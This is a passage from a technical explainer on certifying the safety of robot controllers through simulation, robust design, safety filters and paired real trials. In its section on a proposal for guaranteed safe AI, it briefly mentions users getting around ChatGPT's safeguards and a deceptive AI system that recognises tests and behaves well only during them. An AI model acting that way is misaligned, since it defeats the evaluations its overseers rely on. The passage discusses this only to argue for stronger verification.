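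### Taking the worst of several parameter values

Most simulators have many unknowns besides the deceleration. One way to make them pessimistic is to run each scenario with several plausible values of an uncertain parameter and record the worst outcome.

Pecka and colleagues used this idea with a tracked search-and-rescue robot that can tilt pairs of flippers at its front and rear. The robot had to drive over a wooden pallet, and its reward was the distance it covered in 30 seconds. A policy with six adjustable numbers set the flipper angles based on the robot's pitch and the height of the ground ahead. A simulated run counted as unsafe if the robot toppled, if it hit the ground or the pallet hard, or if a delicate part such as a sensor struck something.

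Pecka and colleagues assumed that this simulator was cautious. They estimated the weights, friction coefficients and other constants by hand, and argued that sufficiently precise estimates would justify the assumption. For influential parameters that they could not estimate well, their rule was to try several values and keep the worst result. They also suggested adding noise to the simulator's inputs and outputs. These steps are sensible, but they do not give a value for δ₂.

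The training method learned a probability distribution over policies and required policies drawn from it to be safe in the simulator at least 80% of the time on average. In the six training runs with this constraint, the average was below 80% most of the time. One run that began near a very safe policy stayed above the threshold, but its reward rose slowly. In two further runs without the constraint, safety fell almost to zero. Pecka and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the irregular shape of the set of safe policies, which a bell-shaped distribution represents poorly.

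The missed threshold did not necessarily endanger the robot, because each policy also had to pass a check in the simulator before it ran on the hardware. The team ran two rounds of ten policies on the real robot and reported that the learning was safe. This is weak evidence that the simulator was pessimistic, since even 20 trials of a single policy without a failure would give a lower bound of only 86% on its probability of being safe. The average reward fell from 0.80 in simulation to 0.73 on the robot before further training raised it to 0.85. The simulator was therefore optimistic about distance, but the method only needed it to be pessimistic about safety.

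Using the worst value in each run is more pessimistic than using the single worst value for all runs. Suppose low grip makes a policy fail in 3% of scenarios, and high grip makes it fail in a different 2%. The single worst value gives p_sim = 0.97, while the run-by-run worst gives 0.95. The 0.97 figure is pessimistic if the grip is fixed but unknown, but if the grip changes from run to run in an unknown way, perhaps along with the scenario, only the 0.95 figure is pessimistic.

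The number of combinations also grows quickly. Testing every combination of five uncertain parameters with three values each requires 243 simulations per scenario. As with the van, the worst combination may lie between the values tried.

### Adding noise the size of the model's error

Instead of guessing which parameters are wrong, engineers can measure how far the model's predictions are from reality. Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, did this for a small wheeled robot on the Robotarium, a shared testbed at Georgia Tech, and for a four-legged walking robot. Their model of both was a "unicycle", a point that moves in the direction it faces and can turn. For the walking robot, this leaves out the legs altogether. The procedure has four steps:

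1. Drive the robot to a random position, give it a random command, and record where it is one model step later (0.033 seconds for the wheeled robot and 0.1 seconds for the walking one).
2. Measure the distance between this result and the model's prediction. Repeat N times and call the largest distance Λ.
3. In the simulator, add a random error to every step, drawn uniformly from all errors of size up to Λ.
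4. Run the controller in N random scenarios, give each run a safety score, and take the lowest score as the bound.

Steps 2 and 4 use the same statistics as the brake measurements. For the wheeled robot, 600 measurements gave Λ = 0.198, so with 95% confidence, at least 99.5% of one-step errors are at most 0.198. The bound agreed with a larger set of 2,400 measurements. For the walking robot, 100 measurements gave a bound that covers 97% of errors at the same confidence.

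In step 4, a crash scored −1 and a successful run received a positive score based on distance. The wheeled robot had to reach a goal among ten fixed obstacles and three moving robots, and the walking robot had to get past five fixed obstacles. If the lowest score in 300 runs is positive, we can be 95% confident that the controller avoids a crash in at least 99% of simulated runs.

Akella and colleagues tried at least ten sets of controllers for each robot before choosing one, so the bound for the chosen set needs the usual correction for picking among several candidates. Vincent and colleagues showed why with 20 plans for turning an egg in a simulated robot hand. When they picked the plan with the best bound, the uncorrected bound fell short of the intended 80% confidence, while a corrected one reached it. The correction takes little extra work in a simulator, since each of ten candidates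 needs only 528 clean runs instead of 299.

The chosen controllers then ran on the hardware without further tuning. The wheeled robot succeeded in all 40 randomized tests and the walking robot in all 10. On their own, these trials give lower bounds of 93% and 74% on the success rates, so they are consistent with the simulated 99% but too few to establish it.

The two 95% statements do not combine into a 90% certificate for the real robots, because the gap was measured over single steps and may not hold over a whole run. Even with noise of the right size, simulated runs can end closer to the intended course than real ones, because random errors partly cancel over many steps while the errors of a robot that always drifts to the left add up.

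### Subtracting a margin

Another approach leaves the simulator unchanged and subtracts a term from its result to account for the gap between the model and the true system. Akella, Rosolia and Ames (2021) do this in *Learning Performance Bounds for Safety-Critical Systems*. They tested it on a Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that balances itself, which had to drive to a target without tilting more than 0.95 radians. The score of a run was 0.95 minus the largest tilt in 15 seconds, so a positive score meant a safe run. The gap can be subtracted directly because two runs whose tilt never differs by more than some amount have scores that differ by at most that amount.

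The calculation used three numbers:

- The average score in the simulator was at least 0.46, even from the worst starting position.
- The average gap between a simulated run and a true run from the same starting position was at most 0.38.
- A penalty for variation between runs was at most 0.08.

The lower bound for the true system was 0.46 − 0.38 − 0.08 = 0, so the Segway only just passed. The first two numbers came from an optimization algorithm that estimates a function from a limited number of noisy samples. Each held with a probability of about 92%, and Akella and colleagues multiplied these probabilities to get an overall confidence of at least 84%. Adding the two error probabilities, about 8% each, and subtracting the sum from 100% gives almost the same confidence.

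Testing the true system directly gave a much better bound of 0.31, with 92% confidence, but took 385 tests, compared with 128 for the indirect method. The indirect method still needed runs of the true system, because the gap can't be measured without them. However, the "true system" was the same simulator with extra noise in the starting position and angles, so the experiment checks the mathematics but does not show how large the gap would be for a physical Segway.

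The bound also concerns a different quantity from p, namely the average score minus a fifth of its standard deviation, which it guarantees is at least zero. If the scores followed a bell curve and only just met this condition, 42% of runs would be unsafe. Subtracting the gap from an average therefore gives a safety probability only if the score is 1 for a safe run and 0 for an unsafe one.

Vincent and colleagues apply the margin to the probability itself, much like the allowance τ for a shift between test and use. If the real failure probability exceeds the simulated one by at most α, the tester adds α to the upper bound on the failure probability. With α = 0.02, no number of failure-free simulated runs can certify a success probability above 98%. Unlike τ, α covers only changes for the worse.

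They tested this on a simulated four-legged robot called Ant, with allowances ranging from 0 to 0.15. "Reality" was the same simulator with a different amount of noise in the starting position. Whenever the actual shift was within the allowance, the bound held at least as often as guaranteed. In a similar test with a simulated running robot, reducing the "real" noise below the simulator's level made the bound hold more often than guaranteed, as expected with a pessimistic simulator. As with τ, the method doesn't provide the size of α, so engineers have to find it another way, which Vincent and colleagues acknowledge may be hard. Engineers can also use paired real and simulated trials, if available, to correct the simulator's bias.

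### Bounding how bad a run can be

A certificate for p treats a gentle bump and a full-speed crash as the same failure. Vincent and colleagues also use rollouts to bound the cost of a run, which for the braking car could be its stopping distance. The value-at-risk at the 99% level is the distance that 99% of stops do not exceed. After 299 simulated stops, the longest one is an upper bound on this distance at 95% confidence. After 10,000 stops, the 84th-longest is enough, so a few freak results no longer determine the bound. As with the failure bound, the tester can allow for a mismatch of up to α by bounding a higher level in the simulator. With α = 0.005, a bound on the 99.5% level in the simulator is valid for the 99% level in reality.

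Value-at-risk does not measure how high the cost gets in the worst 1% of runs. Conditional value-at-risk is the average cost over those runs, and bounding it requires a known upper limit on the cost. Without that limit, an event could be too rare to appear in the sample but costly enough to account for most of the average.

Suppose the cost is the car's impact speed, which is zero if the car stops in time and can't exceed 10 m/s. If a million simulated runs produce no collisions, then with 95% confidence the average impact speed over the worst 1% of runs is at most about 1.2 m/s. The formula gives a bound below the 10 m/s ceiling only after about 15,000 runs, which are easy to do in a simulator but would take a great deal of work on a test track. The 1.2 m/s bound is for the simulated car, and it applies to the real one only if the simulator is pessimistic or the bound is adjusted for the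 mismatch between the two.

### Automated search and verification in 2026

*SMC-ES* (Curcio, Mancini and Tronci, 2026) combines training and simulated testing in one loop. The algorithm trains a neural network on a finite set of scenarios, each consisting of a starting state and a sequence of disturbances, then tests it on freshly drawn scenarios. If the network fails any of them, the algorithm adds the failed scenarios to the training set and trains again. If the network passes them all, it receives a certificate with ε and δ both equal to 1%. A run counts as a failure if it breaks a safety rule or if its total reward falls below a promised minimum, so the certificate covers performance as well as safety.

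Repeating a test until some policy passes risks accepting one that passed by luck, but long tests keep that risk small. Curcio and colleagues report that a policy must succeed in well over 1,000 consecutive scenarios. A policy that fails more than 1% of the time has at most a 0.0043% chance of passing 1,000 in a row, so the chance of such a policy passing in any of 200 attempts is below 1%.

Curcio and colleagues applied the safety part of the test to 25 publicly available policies that had been trained in other ways, covering four simulated walking and hopping robots. Only six passed. Their own method produced verified policies for all four robots. For the hardest, a simulated humanoid, the verified minimum reward was 12,240, which was higher than the average rewards reported for the ten other methods in the comparison. This shows that a policy can earn a strict simulated certificate without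 performing worse in the simulator.

Simulation takes computing time, even if simulated crashes do no damage. Training the humanoid policy took 16.6 hours on up to 1,000 processor cores, equivalent to roughly 10,900 hours on one core. The conventional methods took between 5 and 20 hours on a single graphics processor.

SMC-ES reduces δ₁ very well but leaves δ₂ unresolved. In one set of experiments, Curcio and colleagues added 1% random noise to the sensors and motors to imitate the difference between simulation and reality, and the humanoid's verified reward fell to about 10,980. They did not base the noise level on measurements of a physical robot, and they left transfer to hardware for later work.

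Two follow-up papers took that step. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification*, start with a small region of states in which they can use control theory to prove that a simple controller is safe for an approximate model. They train and verify a network there, enlarge the region, and repeat until verification fails. The final verified region was 6 times the original size for a cart that balances a pole and 224 times for a drone. On physical machines, the final policies also worked in the wind of a powerful fan. The same wind made the simple controller fail on the drone.

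Cao, Curcio and colleagues (2026) used the same method in *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* to find networks that need only 0.5 to 7.5 kB of memory, and moved them to a physical cart and drone without retraining. They trained small networks from the start because compressing a large one after verification would change its behaviour and invalidate the certificate.

Both papers used 5% sensor noise and 1% motor noise, values taken from earlier studies. Successful hardware runs suggest that this much noise was enough for these machines and tasks, but they do not show that the simulator was pessimistic.

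Curcio and colleagues also tested the policies from the first stage of training, which had passed the same kind of verification in the smaller region. The cart policy trained without noise failed to stabilize the pole. Neither drone policy completed its course in a second, more detailed simulator, and the one trained with noise crashed. Curcio and colleagues conclude that a large verified region is essential for transfer and propose its size as a measure of readiness. The course may have taken the drone outside the small region, where the certificate did not apply. Alternatively, the first simulator may have been too optimistic about these policies. A larger region would then help only if training on it also happened to make the policy less sensitive to the simulator's errors.

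## Designing the controller against a pessimistic model

Real and simulated trials both test an existing policy. In robust design, engineers address safety while choosing the controller, so they have the guarantee before the machine first runs.

Suppose, as in the pessimistic simulator, that full braking always slows the car by at least 4.4 m/s². The car then stops from 10 m/s within 11.4 m. The designer therefore makes the controller start braking 11.4 m from the obstacle, the shortest distance that is safe for every deceleration in this range. If it started any later, the car would hit the obstacle when the deceleration is 4.4 m/s². The braking distance would be 2.8 m at 5 m/s and 25.6 m at 15 m/s.

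This guarantee doesn't depend on how often each deceleration occurs. If a wet month makes values near 4.4 m/s² ten times as common, a bound on p from dry-weather trials no longer applies, but 11.4 m is still enough. The guarantee can also cover a bad case that no one has seen. Suppose a film of diesel on the road lowers the deceleration to 4.5 m/s² once in 10,000 stops. A tester who makes 299 stops has a 97% chance of never encountering it, but the designer has already allowed for it because 4.5 is in the set.

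The guarantee holds only if the set contains the real car's behavior. If the 4.4 comes from the 299 brake measurements in the previous section, the certificate for the real car is again p ≥ 0.99 with 95% confidence. Engineers can also widen the set using knowledge that isn't in the measurements, such as the friction of the slipperiest surface in the area where the car will drive.

Braking is an easy case because the lowest deceleration is always the worst. For a drone in gusty wind, the worst gust depends on where the drone is and where it is heading, so finding the safest controller takes a systematic search.

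### Interval Markov decision processes

An interval Markov decision process is a model with finitely many states in which each probability of moving from one state to another is known only to lie in an interval. Badings, Romao and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Control for Dynamical Systems With Non-Gaussian Noise via Formal Abstractions*, build such models from data. Their machines follow linear equations plus random noise of unknown distribution, and the task is to reach a goal region without entering an unsafe one. The method has five steps:

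1. Cut the state space into cells. For the braking car, a cell might contain all distances from 11.0 to 11.5 m combined with all speeds from 9.5 to 10 m/s. Everything outside the mapped area counts as a failure.
2. Define the actions. Each action aims at the centre of some cell. It is available in a cell only if, from every point there, some control input would take the machine exactly to that centre in the absence of noise.
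3. Estimate the probabilities. Take N recorded samples of the noise, add each one to the target point, and count how many results land in each cell.
4. Replace each proportion with an interval that contains the true probability with a chosen confidence.
5. Working backwards from the last time step, find the action in each cell whose worst case is best.

Cutting a continuous space into cells usually loses information, because two points in the same cell may behave differently. Step 2 avoids this because the machine lands at the target point plus noise wherever in the cell it starts, so every point in the cell has the same probabilities. The same N samples also serve for every action. In the braking car, a single press of the pedal can't bring both the distance and the speed to chosen values. Badings and colleagues handle such systems by treating two time steps as one.

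Step 5 solves the equation

V(s) = max over actions of min over allowed P of Σ P(s′)V(s′),

where s is the current cell, the sum runs over the possible next cells s′, and P can be any set of probabilities that lie within the intervals and add up to 1. V is 1 in the goal and 0 in the unsafe region. Solving the equation for the last time step, then the one before it, and so on is known as robust value iteration. The V of the starting cell is then a lower bound on the probability that the controller reaches the goal safely.

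In one step of the calculation, an action has three possible successors, worth 1, 0.5 and 0, with probability intervals [0.80, 0.95], [0.03, 0.15] and [0.01, 0.10]. The lowest allowed probabilities are 0.80, 0.03 and 0.01, which leaves 0.16 to distribute. In the worst case, as much of this as possible goes to the successor worth 0, raising its probability to the limit of 0.10. The remaining 0.07 goes to the middle successor, raising its probability to 0.10. The action's worst-case value is therefore 0.80 × 1 + 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.10 × 0 = 0.85.

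Suppose the raw proportions in the data were 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03. Used directly, they would give the action a value of 0.935. If another action is certain to lead to a cell worth 0.88, a planner using the raw proportions would choose the first action, while the robust planner would choose the second.

### Why point estimates promise too much

Badings and colleagues compared the two kinds of planner on a simulated drone that had to fly around obstacles in turbulence. They computed one controller from intervals and another from the raw proportions, then simulated 10,000 flights with each. The controller computed from raw proportions reached the goal safely much less often than guaranteed, while the one computed from intervals consistently did so more often than guaranteed.

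A likely reason is that a planner searching thousands of cells for the highest value tends to pick actions that look better than they are because of sampling error, as happens when choosing the best of 20 tested policies. The intervals remove that advantage, because an action with poor data gets a wide interval and therefore a low worst case. Noise still affects the plan, as it should. The robust controller took a short, narrow path between the obstacles in light turbulence and a longer, safer path in heavy turbulence.

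The bound for the whole controller holds if all the intervals are correct, so their allowed error probabilities add up. In a second experiment, a satellite had to dock with another while avoiding a third, and the model had 158,125 cells. For an overall confidence of 95%, each interval could have an error probability of only about 8 in a billion. This is less demanding than it looks, because an interval widens slowly as its confidence rises.

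The drone model had 25,515 cells, and each interval had an error allowance of 1%. Those allowances add up to far more than 100%, so the theorem gives no overall confidence for the drone, and the support for its bounds comes from the simulated flights. *Sampling-Based Robust Control of Autonomous Systems with Non-Gaussian Noise* (Badings, Abate and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method with guarantees only for individual intervals. The 2023 paper added the guarantee for the whole model.

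That paper also has a rule that weakens the case for robust design. If no noise sample lands in a cell, Badings and colleagues set the probability of reaching it to zero, so the result again depends on having sampled the bad case. An ordinary 95% confidence interval avoids this problem because, if none of 100 samples lands in a cell, it still allows a probability of up to 3.6%, which the worst-case calculation can use.

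More noise samples do not help with an unknown constant, such as the car's mass in the first section. *Correct-by-Construction Control for Stochastic and Uncertain Dynamical Models via Formal Abstractions* (Badings, Jansen and colleagues, 2023) describes a drone controller that has to reach the required probability for every mass from 0.75 to 1.25 kg.

### Nonlinear machines and the number of cells

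Most real machines are nonlinear, which can make it hard to find the input that leads exactly to a target point. In *Data-Driven Yet Formal Policy Synthesis for Stochastic Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, Nazeri, Badings and colleagues (2025) work out the available actions from data instead. They run the system without noise for a grid of states and inputs and record where each run lands. To cover the states between the grid points, they use a Lipschitz constant, which limits how far apart two nearby states can end up. If the constant is 2, states 0.1 m apart land at most 0.2 m apart under the same input.

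The actions in this version aim at a small region instead of a point, so the probability intervals have to cover every landing point in that region. This makes the intervals wider, but a better formula offsets some of the widening. The earlier formula divided each interval's error allowance by the number of noise samples, which made the intervals unnecessarily wide. Nazeri and colleagues use Clopper–Pearson intervals, which don't need this division and give an unvisited cell an upper limit above zero. On a simulated car-parking task with 10,000 noise samples and 95% overall confidence, the new intervals led to better guarantees than the old ones.

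The method still needs a known Lipschitz constant, and the noise must be independent from step to step and add to the machine's motion. It also needs separate samples of the noise and of the noiseless motion. A simulator can provide these, but someone testing a real drone in wind cannot observe how it would have moved without the wind.

The number of cells is a harder limit. With 100 cells per variable, the distance and speed of the braking car make 10,000 cells, and a machine with six variables has a trillion. The satellite has six variables, and Badings and colleagues kept its model manageable by using only five cells for each of four of them. The model still had 339 million possible transitions. A version with more noise samples had 560 million and did not fit in 64 GB of memory until they merged cells with similar values. Nazeri and colleagues say that their method works only for systems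 with few state variables. A controller that reads camera images has far too many variables for these methods.

### Checking a learned policy's actions one at a time

The interval method replaces the neural network with a table of actions, whereas a safety filter keeps the network and overrides it when necessary. Wabersich, Hewing and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilistic model predictive safety certification for learning-based control*, describe a filter that can work with any learning algorithm. At each time step, the network proposes an action and the filter predicts the resulting state. If a backup plan leads from there to a known safe state for every model error in the allowed set, the filter allows the action. Otherwise, it changes the action as little as possible or falls back on the previous step's backup plan.

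Suppose the braking network acts every 0.1 seconds, and the backup plan is full braking at 4.4 m/s² or more. When the car is moving at 10 m/s and is 13 m from the obstacle, the network proposes to coast. After 0.1 seconds the car would be 12 m away and would need 11.4 m to stop, so the filter allows it. At 12 m the network proposes to coast again, but that would leave only 11 m, so the filter applies the brakes.

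If the filter has a safe option at the start, it will always have one. It allows an action only if a backup plan will exist afterwards, and if it finds no better plan at the next step, it can continue with the old one. The backup plan can be crude. Wabersich and colleagues point out that checking whether a car can still brake to a low speed requires only a short look ahead, while a comfortable drive requires planning much further ahead, which the filter can leave to the network.

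The filter works without using the network's internals, so its guarantee holds for a network of any size and survives retraining. For learned policies, this is a considerable advantage over trials. The filter also works with a human driver, a use that Wabersich and colleagues compare to electronic stability control in cars.

The guarantee involves two probabilities. The first is the probability that the set of model errors, which the designer derives from data, contains the real error at every state and input. The second is the probability that the machine is in its safe region at each time step, which must be at least a chosen level. The guarantee allows some risk at each step because the noise may be unbounded, so no plan can be safe against all of it. This per-step requirement is weaker than requiring the same probability for the whole run. If the probability is 99% at each of 25 steps,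 the chance of staying safe for the whole run could be as low as 75%. To guarantee 99% for the run by adding up the risks, the designer needs 99.96% at each step.

Wabersich and colleagues demonstrated the filter on a simulated car that was learning to follow a path. On a real car, the filter would also need measurements of the distance and speed, and a faulty sensor could cause errors in the filter as easily as in the network.

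### Barrier certificates

A safety filter does its calculations while the machine is running, whereas designers find a barrier certificate in advance. The certificate is a function h of the state that changes only by a limited amount from step to step, and this limit proves that the machine is unlikely to leave the safe region.

In a common version, h is at least 0 inside the safe region and at least 1 outside it, and its expected value rises by at most λ per step. If the machine starts at state x, the expected value of h after k steps is at most h(x) + kλ. Since h is never negative and reaches at least 1 when the machine leaves the region, the chance of leaving within k steps is also at most h(x) + kλ. The probability of staying safe is at least 1 − h(x) − kλ. Suppose the braking run takes 25 steps of 0.1 seconds, h is 0.02 at the start, and λ is 0.001. The bound is then 1 − 0.02 − 0.025,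 or 95.5%.

Checking the expected rise requires the distribution of the disturbances, which engineers rarely have. In March 2026, Wu and colleagues showed how to work from a sample of disturbances instead. Estimating the expected value of h from the sample and adding a margin for error generally guarantees safety for only one time step from one given starting state.

For whole runs they use a stricter kind of function, which is positive only inside the safe region. In every step it has to keep at least a fixed fraction γ of its value, so if it starts positive it stays positive, and the machine stays inside. A fully robust certificate would require this for all possible disturbances. Wu and colleagues require it only for the M disturbances in the sample, and they prove that this is enough for a probabilistic guarantee if

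M ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + m).

Here m is the number of adjustable coefficients in h, and h must be linear in those coefficients. With confidence 1 − δ, a machine that starts where h is positive stays there for k steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^k. For ε = 0.001, δ = 0.05 and 10 coefficients, the formula requires about 26,000 disturbances, and the lower bound on the probability for 25 steps is 97.5%. A function with more coefficients may certify a larger region, but it needs more data.

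This bound gets worse the longer the machine runs. With ε = 0.001, it is below 0.005% after 10,000 steps, which is less than 17 minutes at ten steps a second. Wu, Ong and Xue avoid this problem in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (November 2026) by looking for a robust invariant set, a region inside the safe one that the machine can't leave under any allowed disturbance. For the braking car, it could be standing still with the brakes on. If the machine gets there safely, it stays safe forever, so the only risk is on the way there.

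To bound that risk, they use a function that must grow by at least a factor γ, now greater than 1, at each step until the machine arrives. Suppose the function starts at 0.1, can't exceed 1 before arrival, and grows by at least 10% per step. The machine must then arrive within 25 steps. With the same ε of 0.001, it arrives safely and remains safe for all time with probability at least 0.999^25, or 97.5%.

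Wu and colleagues also prove that such a guarantee requires a robust invariant set. If the safe region contains none, the chance of staying safe forever is zero from every starting point. Intuitively, some run of bad luck could push the machine out of the safe region from wherever it is, and over an infinite time that run will eventually occur.

Both papers use data only to handle the unknown probabilities. The equations of motion must be known exactly, and for the infinite-time result, so must the full range of possible disturbances. For a learned policy, the equations include the network itself. The March paper's worked examples are all polynomial systems, for which existing software can check the conditions on h at every state at once. The November paper also develops its procedure for polynomial systems. A car controlled by a large neural network is not a polynomial system.

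### Testing a policy against a sample of models

Finding the worst case is easy when the model is a table of intervals, but usually intractable when the uncertainty set contains every smooth function that fits the data. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) replaces the full set with M models drawn at random from it, and trains the policy to maximize reward while keeping its expected cost below a limit in all M models. If a collision has a cost of 1 and a safe run has a cost of 0, the expected cost is the probability of a collision, 1 − p, and a limit of 0.01 means that p is at least 0.99.

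The proof requires one sampled model to be close to reality, so it still works if the sample misses the worst model in the set, as it almost certainly will. If some sampled model's predictions are never off by more than ζ, the real expected cost of any policy exceeds its cost in that model by at most Δ, which is proportional to ζ and to the square of the length of the run. Nobody knows which model is the close one, so the policy has to keep its cost below the limit minus Δ in all the sampled models.

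For 95% confidence that at least one randomly drawn model is close enough, the number of models M has to be about 3/q, where q is the chance that a single draw is close enough. The theory becomes impractical because a draw has to be close in every state variable. If the chance is 1% for each variable, a machine with two variables needs about 30,000 models and one with six needs about three trillion. A larger ζ reduces the number of models but increases the margin. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the required number can be large and report that far fewer models were enough in practice.

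The guarantee also covers the policies that the machine tries while learning. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, each keeps its expected cost within the limit. One δ accounts for the chance that no sampled model is close to reality, and the other for the chance that the data rule out the true behaviour. After each run, the algorithm uses the new data to correct any sampled model that falls outside the plausible range. The models then differ less, and policies that looked too risky at first may become acceptable. Engineers have to supply some knowledge at the start, including a set of models that is small enough for at least one policy to be safe in all of them.

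In two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a cart, the algorithm stayed within its limit throughout training. A version that applied the limit only to the average model exceeded it in both. This agrees with what Badings and colleagues found for the drone, although the uncertainty here is in the equations of motion.

Vignola and colleagues then used the method on a small remote-controlled race car that had to drive around a pile of tyres, acting 60 times a second. In three training runs, the car began with a policy trained on recorded drives, then improved on it while keeping the energy lost in collisions within the limit. The version that used an average lost more energy in collisions. For this test they replaced the models in the theorem with an ensemble of neural networks, so the proof doesn't cover the car.

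A limit on expected collision energy restricts only the average, so it can still allow an occasional hard crash. Vignola and colleagues aim to add constraints that apply to every state in future work.

### A proposal for advanced AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes the same approach for AI systems in general. Developers of sufficiently capable AI would have to provide a quantitative safety guarantee with three components. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof or a bound that anyone can check. In the braking example, the world model would be the range of decelerations, the safety specification would be the rule against touching the obstacle, and the verifier's output would be the line of arithmetic that gives 11.4 m.

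Dalrymple and colleagues argue against relying on tests for reasons similar to those for robust design in the braking example, but the stakes are higher. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, and users found ways around its safeguards within a day. People will also search for inputs that cause harm, so the inputs a system receives in use won't resemble a random sample from the test distribution. A deceptive system might recognise the test and behave well only during it. Dalrymple and colleagues draw a comparison with bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better engineering theory later brought the rate below 0.4%.

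The obvious objection is that nobody has a trustworthy model of the open world. A proof about an AI system that talks to millions of people would require a model of what those people might do as a result, whereas a proof about a car needs one number for the brakes.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model only has to include the effects that matter for the specification, and that it should overstate them where possible, as the pessimistic simulator does. The guarantee can also rest on a set of models or a probability distribution over them. This is a good answer for a system with a narrow job. If the specification is that a drone must not hit anything, the model needs to cover little more than the drone, the wind and the obstacles. The answer is less convincing for a general assistant, because the effects that matter then include most of what people do. The specification is also difficult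 to write, and Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that harm and causation are hard to define formally.

The 2026 results on barrier certificates and sampled models are still far from this goal. Wu and colleagues can now guarantee safety for all time, but only for machines whose equations they know. Vignola and colleagues can train a real race car to avoid a pile of tyres, but their proof applies to a different kind of model from the one the car used.

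## Correcting simulator results with paired real trials

A pessimistic simulator and a robust controller both need a model that is at least as harsh as reality, and engineers often can't confirm that theirs is. A braking simulator, for example, might be too harsh on wet roads and too lenient on dry ones, and nobody might know which error is larger. Another approach allows the simulator to err in either direction, measures its average error in a small number of real trials, and subtracts that error from the simulated result. The simulator's outcomes then only have to help predict which real runs will fail.

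Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed the method for any problem with a few expensive measurements and many cheap predictions. For the braking car, it works as follows:

1. Draw n conditions (road surface, load, tyre wear) from the distribution of use. Run the policy in each one twice, on the real car and in the simulator, and score every run 1 if it is safe and 0 if not.
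2. Draw N more conditions from the same distribution and run the policy on them in the simulator only.
3. Take the average simulated score from step 2 and add the average difference, real minus simulated, from step 1.

If Y is a real score and f a simulated one, the estimate is

(average of f over the N runs) + (average of Y − f over the n pairs).

The second term is called the rectifier. The expected value of the estimate is E[f] + E[Y] − E[f], which equals E[Y], the true safety probability p. The simulator's average cancels, so the estimate is unbiased however wrong the simulator is. If a broken simulator outputs a crash every time, the first term is 0 and the rectifier is the success rate in the real trials, so the estimate equals that rate.

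The width of the confidence interval does depend on the simulator. The variance of the estimate is

Var(f)/N + Var(Y − f)/n.

More simulation shrinks only the first term. The second term is small if simulated runs usually end the same way as their paired real runs. A simulator with the right overall crash rate doesn't help if its crashes occur in the wrong runs.

### An example with invented numbers

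Suppose an early version of the braking policy makes 100 paired runs and 10,000 more in simulation. In the pairs, 80 real runs and 85 simulated ones are safe, and 86% of the simulation-only runs are safe. The simulator is therefore optimistic, and the previous methods couldn't use it without a margin. The table gives two ways the pairs could produce the totals of 80 and 85.

| Outcome of the pair | High agreement | No agreement |
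|---|---|---|
| Safe in both | 80 | 68 |
| Safe only in simulation | 5 | 17 |
| Safe only in reality | 0 | 12 |
| Crash in both | 15 | 3 |

In both cases the rectifier is −5 points and the estimate is 81%. With high agreement, the usual 95% interval is about ±4.3 points. The 100 real runs alone would give ±7.8, and matching ±4.3 without the simulator would take about 330 real runs. In the second column, the simulated crashes are unrelated to the real ones, and the interval is ±10.5 points, wider than with the real runs alone. More simulation hardly changes either result. With a million simulated runs, the high-agreement interval would still be ±4.3.

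A tester can reduce the error that a poor simulator adds by multiplying the simulated scores by a weight, which should be near 0 for a useless simulator. But the tester has to estimate the weight from the same few pairs, which adds error of its own. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for normally distributed scores, the weighted estimate is more accurate than the real data alone only if the correlation between real and simulated scores exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of pairs. This threshold is 0.24 for 20 pairs and 0.10 for 100.

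Choosing the weight and computing the interval from the same pairs can also make the interval too narrow. In a test on protein data with 20 labelled examples, Mani and colleagues found that such intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time, even though the predictions were good (a correlation of 0.81). Splitting the labelled data avoids this problem but raises the correlation needed.

### SureSim

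In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (October 2025), Badithela and colleagues applied the method to a robot arm that picks up objects and puts them down elsewhere. Their version, SureSim, computes intervals that are valid for any number of trials. Much like the sequential braking test, it computes a running score for every candidate value of the average, and the interval consists of the values whose score stays below a threshold.

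The team collected about 120 real objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a single photograph. For the simulation-only runs, they used more than 2,100 other 3D models. Runs earned partial credit, such as 0.5 for a successful grasp, so the team bounded an average score rather than a safety probability.

They tested two policies, each with 60 paired evaluations and at 90% confidence:

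- The first was a diffusion policy, a network that generates movements by gradually removing noise. It had learned from 200 demonstrations of putting a tomato on a plate and now had to handle other objects. The correlation between real and simulated scores was about 0.7. With 700 extra simulations, the average width of the interval fell from 0.187 to 0.160, and matching this without a simulator would have taken over 25% more hardware trials by the paper's count of trials saved.
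- The second was π0, a general-purpose robot model that they had fine-tuned on seven objects. With a correlation of 0.59 and about 2,100 extra simulations, the saving was just over 20%.

To get even this much correlation, the team used the same random seed in reality and in simulation, because a diffusion policy acts partly at random. They also ran each simulated case from 20 slightly different starting positions and averaged the scores.

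No version of SureSim improved on the real trials alone when the hardest of π0's four starting positions was left out. The remaining real scores averaged 0.98, and their correlation with the simulated scores was about −0.05. The differences between real and simulated scores had a variance of 0.029, about twice the 0.014 variance of the real scores.

This is a worry for safety certificates because a policy worth certifying almost always succeeds, so its real outcomes vary very little. A few false alarms in the simulator can then add more variance than the simulator removes. If p is 0.99 and the simulator adds unrelated crashes in 2% of runs, the variance of the differences is three times that of the real outcomes.

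The experiment also departed from the proof, which requires the simulation-only conditions to come from the same distribution as the real ones. There is no large collection of real objects with matching 3D models, so Badithela and colleagues removed library objects unlike any real one and treated the rest as comparable. In the run with all four positions, π0's simulated score averaged 0.82 on the real objects' models and 0.77 on the library's. The corrected estimate is therefore about 0.78, although the real runs averaged 0.825. Some of this gap may be chance. But if the library objects are harder, the rectifier can't reveal it, because nobody tested them on the real robot.

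### Control variates in driving

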